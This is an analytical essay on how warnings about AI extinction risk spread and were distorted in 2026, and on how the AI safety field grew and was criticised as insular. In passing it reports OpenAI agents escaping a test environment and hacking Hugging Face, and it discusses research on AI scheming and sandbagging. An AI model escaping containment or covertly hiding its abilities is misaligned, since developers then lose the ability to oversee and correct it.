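|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's *TIME* article | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The 2023 statement | No | No | No | Yes | Only by implication |
| MIRI's advert, as rcc describes it | Named but not explained | No | No | Yes | Yes |
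| Coxon's opening post | Yes | No | No | Hinted at | No |
| Coxon's whole thread | Yes | Hinted at | No | Yes | Yes |

The thread touches on the problem of goals only in insider phrases, such as the attempt to "speedrun alignment". A reader learns that AI will be able to acquire power, but not why it would resist correction or want to use that power against people. Karnofsky predicted this gap, which readers can easily fill with ideas from films about evil robots.

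But the fourth post explains something the five claims don't: why anyone would build something they believe could kill them. It also complicates Karnofsky's account, in which people join the race because they have heard about AI's power but missed the danger. Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as understanding the danger very well and racing because of it, and better explanations wouldn't stop people who reason that way.

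### Colleagues and the chief executive

Several people in the industry publicly backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan clearly on track. Two other Anthropic researchers called the account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was a time for extreme caution.

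On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo pointed out, the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. Amodei endorsed the yardstick's fourth claim and offered his own version of the fifth.

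Commentators explained the thread's reach differently. paddo credited the replies, because one departing employee's claim becomes much more credible when senior colleagues confirm it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought AI's growing abilities had made people readier to listen, and that fear is the simplest story to spread. Forlini's explanation, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), included worries about jobs and data centres, and a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These causes acted at the same time, so the view counts can't show how much each contributed. It is doubtful that the wording was decisive, because Leike and Sharma had given similar warnings to far smaller audiences.

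### What the news repeated

Journalists mostly conveyed the threat, but with small changes that made it sound firmer. *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (Italiano, 2026) applied the word "top" to a pretraining researcher who had joined the company in July. It also changed the belief that AI "could" kill everyone to a belief that it "can" by 2030. Forlini's headline attributed the claim to Coxon, although the thread attributes it to the people building AI. One man's opinion is weaker evidence than a report of what a whole industry privately thinks.

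Some versions lost more of the message. The summary with Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) keeps the race and the gamble with people's lives but drops extinction, so readers might think of crashes or unsafe products. Angus (2026), in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING*, quoted Coxon as saying that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", leaving out the word "all". Without it, the sentence could describe a very large disaster rather than extinction. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* kept "could kill us all" but called Coxon a "Doomsayer", a label that invites readers to dismiss him.

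Coxon also simplified the message himself. In CBS News' *Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that AI is safe to use today but that its development "doesn't look that different from" *Terminator*. The comparison conveys that machines might fight back, which the thread omitted, but it also suggests malice and metal soldiers.

Rebecca Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) quoted the thread accurately and at length, but its title presents a danger as an intention. "They" appear to be the people building AI, whom the subtitle calls "The Worshippers of Machines". Coxon had described frightened people trapped in a race, which calls for a different response than a plot does.

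The proposed remedy changed too. The digital rights group Fight for the Future wrote on 14 September that the heads of the leading companies were calling for a "pause". This was wrong in Amodei's case, since he had just explained that pacing didn't mean halting. Under pacing, his company could still train its next model, which a pause would prevent.

### How Hubinger's estimate changed

Hubinger's figure was a probability above 10 per cent that everyone would die within ten years, and most retellings left out at least one of the probability, the period and the outcome.

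| Version | What it keeps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | All humans dead, above 10 per cent, within the next decade | |
| Forlini | All three parts | Nothing important |
| paddo's summary | Extinction, over 10 per cent | "Within the next decade" became "this decade" |
| paddo, near the end of the same post | 10 per cent | Lost "greater than" and the period |
| Interconnects | Extinction, above 10 per cent | Lost the period |
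| Angus | AI could kill all humans | Lost the figure and the period |

The slip from "the next decade" to "this decade" shortens the period from ten years to a little over four. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent over ten years and stays constant, it is about 1 per cent a year, or a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. A risk of 10 per cent by the end of 2030 would mean about 2.4 per cent a year, more than twice as much. The body of paddo's post quotes the original correctly, so the writer had read it and still changed it when summarising, as people in the transmission experiments did.

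The estimate was also a personal judgement, as Hubinger made clear and paddo repeated. Readers who saw only the number could mistake it for a company's official finding or a measurement.

### Was it marketing?

Coxon had written that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", but many people suspected it was. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, described a billionaire campaign to profit from panic and noted reports that Coxon had spent only about six weeks, or at most a few months, at Anthropic. Solnit offered a good explanation for the suspicion, which is that destructive power is still power, and power excites people. Karnofsky had worried that listeners who heard "dangerous" would think "powerful" and want to build AI. These listeners also connected danger with power, but they concluded that someone was trying to sell them AI.

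Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher on artificial general intelligence, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had believed in AI doom long before joining the industry, and had timed the announcement with help from a network of effective altruists skilled at manipulating the media. The accusation is odd because the movement had spent years avoiding journalists.

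The thread's release was coordinated to some extent. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. paddo considered this an ordinary press embargo. Interconnects offers a similar explanation, that Coxon probably asked advocacy groups for help but nobody expected the result. Planning a launch doesn't make a warning insincere, and calling the company irresponsible and suggesting a possible ban on improving its models would be a strange way to advertise it. Suspicion of advertising is more reasonable when the warning comes from executives, who can agree that their technology is dangerous and then ask the public to trust them with it.

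Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, argued in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can distrust AI companies without dismissing the danger. Greer wanted strict regulation to hold companies accountable for the harm they had already done and to prevent future harm. This message does not explain how AI might escape control, but it avoids the inference that a self-interested speaker must be wrong.

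### Did it lack a remedy?

Forlini had the opposite complaint, that the warning was sincere but useless. A friend who reports on arts and culture had asked, "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it?" Forlini found no answer in the thread, which named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no new law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting".

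The sixth post mentions agreements between companies and a temporary ban, so it did claim that something would help. But readers could easily miss it five posts below the one that went viral, and it gave ordinary readers nothing to do. Only the last post asks for action, and it addresses AI researchers. Forlini also wanted evidence of negligence, such as emails or screenshots. That is a fair but separate request, because a company could follow all its own rules and still build something it couldn't control.

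Politicians noticed the warning. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". Senator Sanders's bill was not a response to it, because he had announced the bill five days earlier. In Interconnects, Lambert feared the attention would backfire because enthusiasts for rapid AI development would use the extreme warnings as an excuse to reject all safety work. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously. A commenter replied that the Hugging Face hack had already demonstrated a serious loss of control. Lambert's prediction is plausible, but in September it was still too early to know whether he was right.

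### What the public believes

Before the thread, a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries found that extinction came last among their concerns about AI. A ranking doesn't measure how worried people are, because someone alarmed by every danger still has to put one last. But last place is a poor result after two years of prominent warnings, and it fits the view that a prediction of extinction persuades few people who don't know the reasons for it.

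Critics of such warnings often fear that they distract the public from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then asked about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

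These experiments are better evidence than most in this debate, because participants were randomly assigned the headlines they saw. They also suggest that people don't have a fixed amount of worry. But the participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas the events of September 2026 filled the news for weeks. The experiments didn't measure attention in newspapers or parliaments, which is limited even if an individual's concern is not. They also didn't test whether people who became more worried had any idea how AI might cause a catastrophe.

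Evidence from after September is thin. In *5 ALARM FIRE ALERT*, a newsletter of 18 October, Coleman (2026) reported that 68 per cent of American voters supported both a pause on the most advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Support was higher among Democrats (72 per cent) than among Republicans (63 per cent), and one voter in twenty wanted to continue as now. Coleman did not give the pollster, date or exact question alongside these figures, so they deserve little weight. A question that combines a pause with a ban also can't show how many people want each. Without results from the same question before September, the figures can't show that the thread changed anyone's mind.

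Coleman begins with machines that build smarter machines, but says "the real danger" is a small club of owners with unprecedented power, and mentions loss of control only briefly afterwards. People can therefore support a ban on superintelligence for a very different reason from Yudkowsky's. The difference may not matter in a vote on a ban, but it would if companies offered to share their profits more widely instead, because that would address Coleman's main concern but not Yudkowsky's.

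### Firebell

In November 2026 Katja Grace, known for large surveys of AI researchers, proposed Firebell, a membership campaign designed to keep its message from changing (Grace 2026, in *Memo*). People would join by endorsing a single statement calling AI a dire threat to humanity and declaring an emergency. Members would then "make noise" by spreading the message and recruiting others. They might talk to their families at Thanksgiving, write to politicians, wear bell-shaped earrings or ring real bells across a city at eight every evening. Leaderboards might show who had recruited the most people.

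Grace hoped that a single simple statement would minimise message drift and make it easier to police. The design could help, because members would send newcomers to the Firebell website, where each recruit would see the original wording. In the experiment on nuclear energy, access to the original articles greatly reduced distortion, though the messages still turned negative. Firebell's members would also have to explain the statement in their own words at dinner, and the reasons they gave for it could drift as much as they would without the website.

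The statement as outlined is also close to the kind Karnofsky had warned against, since it declares a danger without explaining how it arises. It does say that the threat is to humanity, which leaves less room for the idea that one country could win by building AI first. It gives new members something to do, which is to pass the alarm on, but that lowers the risk only if the alarm eventually reaches someone who can reduce it. Grace had not settled the wording and was asking for feedback, so there was still time to add a reason and a remedy. Each would make the statement more useful, but would also give people one more thing to disagree about before signing.

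## Who came into AI safety after 2023

Grace's Firebell would accept anyone willing to endorse a statement and pass it on. People who fear dilution expect such recruits to be worse than those who came in through long reading and personal contact. "Worse" could mean that they do weaker research, understand the argument less well, behave badly or lose interest after a few months. These faults don't always occur together. For example, a volunteer who has never trained a model may be able to explain why an AI would resist correction when a gifted engineer who applied for the stipend can't.

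| Kind of quality | What would measure it | What there is instead |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Blind ratings of work by people who entered before and after 2023 | Admission rates, and the later careers of people from one training programme |
| Understanding | A test of whether newcomers can explain all five claims in the AI risk argument | Surveys of how worried people are, and the impressions of LessWrong's moderators |
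| Conduct | Threats and violence per thousand participants | A few well-known cases, with no reliable count of participants |
| Staying power | The share still active two or three years later | The same programme's figures, mostly for people who joined before the surge |

### More applicants than jobs

The best-documented way into research is the mentoring programme MATS. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, a period that began at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also reported that MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which admits about 4 per cent of applicants.

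The number of jobs grew much more slowly. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, a little over half of them in technical research. If applications elsewhere grew as fast as those to MATS, there were about seven times as many applications for each job as in 2022. The number of applicants per job may have risen less, because one person may apply to several programmes and try again the next year.

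Pranjal Garg is one of these applicants. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes spending months on mostly unsuccessful applications in the field, reading one mentor's page after another. Garg then collected the projects on offer at MATS and three other programmes (SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp), sorted them by theme and published the results in December 2026. These programmes evidently reject some people who are willing to do careful work without pay.

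MATS has reported that about 80 per cent of people who finished the programme before 2025 still work on AI safety. That is a high share, but most of them applied when there was less competition for jobs, and MATS had picked people who seemed likely to stay. A better test would compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out.

### Why the average can fall while the number of strong applicants rises

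A twentyfold increase in applications probably didn't bring twenty times as many strong applicants. Many of the most motivated people had already found MATS when few others had heard of it, so such people would make up a smaller share of the larger applicant pool.

The numbers in this example are invented. Strong applicants score 80 out of 100 and everyone else scores 40. Reviewers pass 90 per cent of the strong applicants and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the others. The programme has 25 places and fills them at random from those who pass.

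| Invented example | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 2,000 |
| Strong applicants | 20 | 100 |
| Average score | 48 | 42 |
| Applicants who pass one review | 26, including 18 strong ones | 280, including 90 strong ones |
| Strong people admitted after one review | About 17 of 25 | About 8 of 25 |
| Strong people admitted after two reviews | About 16 of 17 | About 20 of 25 |

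The average score falls, although there are five times as many strong applicants. With only one review, the programme ends up with a weaker intake than before, because so many weak applicants get through by mistake. A second review solves this if the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. But the staff now have to do 2,280 reviews, up from 100 when one round was enough.

So a mentor who complains that applicants are getting worse and a director who says the intake has never been better could both be right. Complaints about the average applicant are weak evidence that the field is getting worse, unless the people selecting applicants no longer have time to assess them all.

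Time for vetting applicants appears to be short. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, Dovetail, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet", and that dealing with someone he already knows is much easier. Favoring people one knows saves work, but it denies good newcomers a chance along with bad ones.

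Employers may complain more about the kind of people applying than about their ability. In late 2023 and early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people who led or hired for technical safety teams. The strongest demand was for people who could design and run experiments well, and growing teams also wanted people who could manage others. A surge of beginners can meet the first need fairly soon, but managers take years to develop. Some academics complain instead that the field's trainees rediscover known methods.

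The field now deliberately recruits people without the usual credentials. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers funded or free programmes for people outside universities and AI companies, and notes that most of them require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Some newer programmes, such as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, look for experience instead. Governance programmes also take people from varied backgrounds. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from a range of professions, some of whom worked on subjects entirely new to them. Dropping a formal requirement needn't lower standards when a programme can take only a few of its applicants, but it does make choosing among them harder.

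### Protesters and volunteers

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Holly Elmore founded its American branch. Fortune (2026) distinguishes PauseAI from Stop AI, a group that took direct action against OpenAI in 2025.

Reliable membership figures are hard to find, partly because it isn't clear who counts as a member. Anyone can join PauseAI's Discord chat server, for example, without becoming a member. Attendance at protests is easier to judge, and the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

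Transformer describes the marchers as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest. One carried a sign demanding a pause from anyone not "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", alluding to the OpenAI board's explanation for dismissing Altman in 2023. Few people who had just heard about AI risk on television would have understood it. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had been a fellow of the Frame programme for video makers. So the marchers seem to have been largely people who already followed the subject closely, rather than the less informed people whom the fear of dilution is about.

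Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer, is closer to a true newcomer. She told Huck magazine that after losing her religious faith, she began studying biology alongside astrophysics, hoping to extend human life. She then became convinced that AI might kill everyone before she could grow old. She has since handed out leaflets, organised media campaigns and given public talks. She also sees benefits in AI and thinks there is still time to change course. Nothing in this account suggests a careless or opportunistic recruit, though magazines tend to choose vivid characters.

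Someone who expects extinction within two years may burn out, or lose heart if the two years pass without a catastrophe. Rehman says she cries about the danger a few times a week. Researchers with a salary and colleagues can probably keep going longer.

In November 2026 grassroots organisers were asking for more people as well as more money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued that such groups had received very little funding compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates wrote that a group that is always short of money gets used to scarcity and may hold back when it could be ambitious. Gates thought there was probably little time left to slow AI down, and wanted donors to provide money within weeks rather than months.

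This was an appeal for support by the founder of a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and most of the organisations covered had written their own descriptions, which nobody had checked. Still, groups that have to advertise for volunteers probably don't have too many.

### Publicity, progress or pay?

Pay may explain some of the applications for research posts, though it can't explain why people volunteer for groups with so little money. Transformer puts the average stipend for a computer science PhD at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so a student who wants to work on AI has a strong reason to look beyond universities.

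Training programmes also reach people who may never have read about AI risk. *MATS Residency Winter 2027* (Waudo, 2026) advertised a fully funded MATS place, open to applicants worldwide, on a general website for young people that also promotes scholarships and UNICEF internships. Ten years earlier, most people would have heard of such an opportunity from a friend or on LessWrong.

Fashion also draws people to AI safety. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that so many people wanted to work on one popular branch of this research because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and "there is free pizza".

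The timing of applications could help separate the causes. Applications should have jumped after Yudkowsky's article or Coxon's thread if publicity was the main cause, and after the release of much better models if people were responding to AI progress. But most programmes open applications only briefly, once or twice a year, so several possible causes occur between rounds. Programmes could also ask applicants what drew them, but few of those who came for the money will say so.

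AI progress is probably the underlying cause, because without it there would be much less publicity and no companies paying such high salaries. Publicity affects who notices the field, and salaries affect who can afford to switch careers. It is therefore hard to judge the effect of publicity alone from the people who joined between 2023 and 2026. For example, someone who joined after reading a frightening article may have believed it only because they had already used ChatGPT.

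People who join AI safety for the salary may also do excellent research. Their motives become a concern when good safety work would cost their employer money, or when a better-paid job opens up on the team that makes the models more powerful. Few studies follow entrants long enough to observe what they do in these situations.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

The worst fear about publicity was that someone frightened by the warnings would turn to violence. The main account of the attack on Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), and its claims are allegations.

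At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a fire on top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document in three parts.

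The first part of the document said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, advocated further killings, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger he thought AI posed to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years earlier under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that PauseAI counted about 34 messages from him. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous" enough that someone flagged it.

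His language became more urgent over time. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes him as writing, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." KRDO reported an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast in which he talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurance company UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

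PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) "unequivocally" condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment, and wished Altman and his family safety. Both PauseAI and Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

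Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over the device and the attempted destruction of property. He also faces state charges, including attempted murder, that carry between 19 years and life in prison (Newsday, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf two days before the attack, and were considering whether anyone had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

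At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not seeking this at the time. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

### Do warnings radicalise people?

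Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that attacking one of them is the lesser evil. Transformer compares this reasoning to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves several. Moreno-Gama wrote in the language of the extinction argument, so the warnings at least gave him a way to describe what he feared and whom he blamed.

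But he is a poor example of someone misled by a headline. He had spent about two years in online discussions of AI risk and had written his own essays on it. He had clearly absorbed the claims that AI may exceed human abilities and that it could cause extinction. His worst mistake concerned the last claim in the argument, that certain actions would lower the risk. Killing one chief executive would not stop OpenAI, let alone its competitors, and would discredit the people trying to restrain these companies by law. Slow channels don't guard against this mistake unless they also teach people what to do and what never to do.

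The Center for AI Safety tried to enforce such a limit when it broke with John Sherman over his podcast remark about burning down the labs. He was speaking hypothetically, but the organisation said the connotations of such statements didn't reflect its values. It was right to take this seriously, since a listener who is already angry may take a hypothetical literally. Sherman still describes AI in very strong terms, and argues that campaigners should reach worried parents and neighbours through the concerns they already have.

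The case for organised politics is that it gives frightened people something useful to do. PauseAI describes itself as offering a "peaceful, democratic path". Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published by 80,000 Hours, proposes seven projects that millions of people could help with, and argues that politicians are very afraid of public opinion. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, denies that involving the public is very dangerous, and criticises people who think of the public as a "wild and crazy god" that someone might wake.

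Organised groups can also notice when one of their own people may be dangerous. In November 2025, after a report that someone associated with Stop AI had threatened OpenAI's employees, the group alerted security staff at the major AI developers. It knew of no specific threat, but publicly asked the person to get in touch. Being on PauseAI's server, however, didn't prevent Moreno-Gama's attack. He posted 34 messages there in two years, about one every three weeks, which hardly made him part of a group whose members know and can restrain one another.

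Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because climate change is gradual and billions of people contribute to it, while warnings about AI often name a few companies and a deadline a few years away.

One attack is very weak evidence about any of this. Suppose we would expect 0.5 attacks over these years without warnings about extinction, and 1 with them. If attacks happen independently, the chance of exactly one is about 30 per cent at the lower rate and 37 per cent at the higher rate. A single attack is therefore nearly as likely if the warnings had no effect as if they doubled the rate. We also can't know what a man in an acute mental health crisis would have done if he had never heard of AI risk.

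People might attack those involved in AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed an unpopular data centre. Within two days of the firebombing, police arrested two other people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

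The public reaction also differed from what people who fear "doomers" would expect. People who worked on AI safety quickly condemned the firebombing, while many commenters on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Their comments seemed to express hostility to rich executives more than fear of extinction, and that hostility evidently did not come from reading the Sequences.

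## Whether fidelity norms made the community insular and deferential

People who feared dilution worried about letting the wrong people in. Their critics worry about whom the slow route kept out, and about what happens to a group that talks mostly to itself. Put together from several critics, the charge is a chain:

1. Long reading and personal vetting favour people who resemble the existing members.
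2. People who reject the arguments leave, so those who stay have accepted them.
3. The material is too long for most members to check, so they rely on a few trusted figures.
4. When outsiders object, members assume that the outsiders have misunderstood.

If this is right, an early mistake could persist for years among clever, well-read people. But a community can also become insular because its members live in the same city or depend on the same donors, so signs of insularity aren't enough to show that long reading caused it.

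### Who gets in

In a late-2025 investigation for Transformer, Celia Ford described a field in which funders, employers, friends and partners overlap. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Ford warned that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, so the network was at least willing to fund criticism of itself.

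Ford didn't count these ties, and acknowledged that academics often marry one another too. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data allow a rough comparison with AI ethics, which has no equivalent of the Sequences and no tradition of avoiding journalists. Among safety researchers, 73.5 per cent of collaborations were with other safety specialists, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. In links between papers rather than authors, safety was less closed than ethics, at 46.5 per cent against 61.6. A field can evidently become closed without long reading. However, the data cover only conference papers and leave out people who publish only on LessWrong, where fidelity norms are probably strongest.

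The field's demographics are lopsided. Transformer reports that few women hold technical roles in AI safety, although a 2025 survey found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. The slow, high-fidelity route into the field may contribute, since men were about twice as likely as women to say that LessWrong had drawn them into effective altruism. But computer science is also mostly male, so a field that recruits programmers would start out mostly male whatever it asked them to read. Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of the Frame Fellowship who grew up in India, is more concerned about the effect than the cause, and doubts that people who have never asked him how he feels can design a solution that benefits him.

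Some readers who replied to Transformer disputed the charge. One thought most of it was a few years out of date, because training programmes that recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists before ChatGPT now recruit more widely. BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises on LinkedIn. Another, who wanted a more balanced article, pointed to the British AI Security Institute, which had courted traditional academics and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to support in a £15 million grant round.

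### Who stays

Some selection of AI safety leaders by belief is unavoidable. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders* noted that people who expect human-level AI to be far off have less reason to become leaders in the field, and that people worried about present-day harm often call themselves AI ethicists instead. Agreement among the leaders is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

hbesceli, the former CEA employee, describes a subtler filter in effective altruism. Some people share the movement's principles but not its conclusions or its fondness for numbers. Others see them as less "aligned" and as weaker candidates for jobs, so they feel less at home and drift away. hbesceli gives no figures. A commenter on a 2026 essay by Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, offers a personal example. The commenter doesn't work on AI and still wants to do as much good as possible,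 but finds that people at the movement's conferences can rarely help with other work and sometimes look down on it. In this case the movement's settled view of AI did the filtering, and the length of its texts had little to do with it.

People who stay in the community criticise it too. In the 2024 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 experts said what mistakes they thought the AI safety movement had made. The question was open-ended, so an expert who didn't mention a particular mistake may still have thought the movement had made it.

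| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Underrating public support and policy | 3 |

Those who called the field insular complained that it neglected academic journals, social science and AI ethics, and used off-putting jargon such as "p(doom)". Elmore, of PauseAI, came closest to blaming the fear of dilution. She suspected that rationalists had kept to themselves on purpose, and recalled people in AI safety lamenting that stupid or irrational newcomers were flooding in. A commenter on the LessWrong post about these answers, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, said they had not had that experience.

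The 17 interviewees weren't a random sample. One reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the introduction to the interviews, considered them less independent of Open Philanthropy than the people who wrote another paper on AI risk. That makes it more telling that nearly half of them volunteered that the field was too insular. They also disagreed with one another. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Some wanted milder language, but Krueger wanted people to say more openly that AI might take over.

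### Research that outsiders rarely check

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at ordinary machine learning conferences. They said that they were too busy, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how insularity hurt interpretability research. Around 2021, people from the AI safety community began to study the insides of language models, which language researchers had been studying since at least 2016. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Language researchers complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. For example, one popular guide credited a 2022 paper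 with activation patching, which tests what part of a model does by swapping its internal signals, but other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The newcomers had plenty to read, but popular guides often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

There were other causes too. The newcomers' approach was new in computer vision, where it started, and repeated earlier work only when they moved to language. Some also avoided publishing because they feared helping companies build more powerful AI. Many language researchers, in turn, did not know that the forums existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the subject popular, and the two groups have since moved closer together. Saphra co-wrote a November 2026 review of the subject, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), with other academics who study language models, a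 researcher at Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio.

A more serious complaint came from the British AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and delighted researchers and the press by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign request for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the research collapsed.

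Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in studies of scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that attributes intentions to machines. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They treated this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but an obedient model would do the same. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main papers they discussed had been formally peer reviewed. They thought the risk of bias came partly from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They also praised the field for sharing its code and data, and said they wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously.

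The comparison with ape-language research doesn't fit the charge against fidelity norms very well. Ape-language researchers worked in ordinary academic psychology, and enthusiasm and the prospect of fame were enough to mislead them. The man who corrected them had started as a believer. A conclusion reached by weak methods can still be true. The Hugging Face hack of 2026 is harder to dismiss than a role-play, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents were scheming.

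Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their own limitations. One person classified the papers, and the study had no comparison group of other AI papers, so the result can't show that alignment researchers check one another's work less than other AI researchers do.

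Defenders of the forums reply that conventional peer review is slow and often poor. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly delegate the work to ChatGPT. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed discussions within days, and a determined commenter there may test an argument more thoroughly than two overworked reviewers would. But commenters who have all read the same things are better at finding flaws in reasoning than at noticing a missing literature, so they would miss a case like activation patching. A commenter on the survey of experts agreed that the field needed more contact with academia and thought that writing for publication often improves the science, because it forces authors to combine theory with experiments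 and to use terms other people understand.

### Relying on trusted figures

Few people have time to check every step of the argument about AI risk, so most members of the community take some of it on trust. Ole Jorgensen, one of the 17 experts, thought many did so without noticing. Another, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship" towards the field's leading thinkers.

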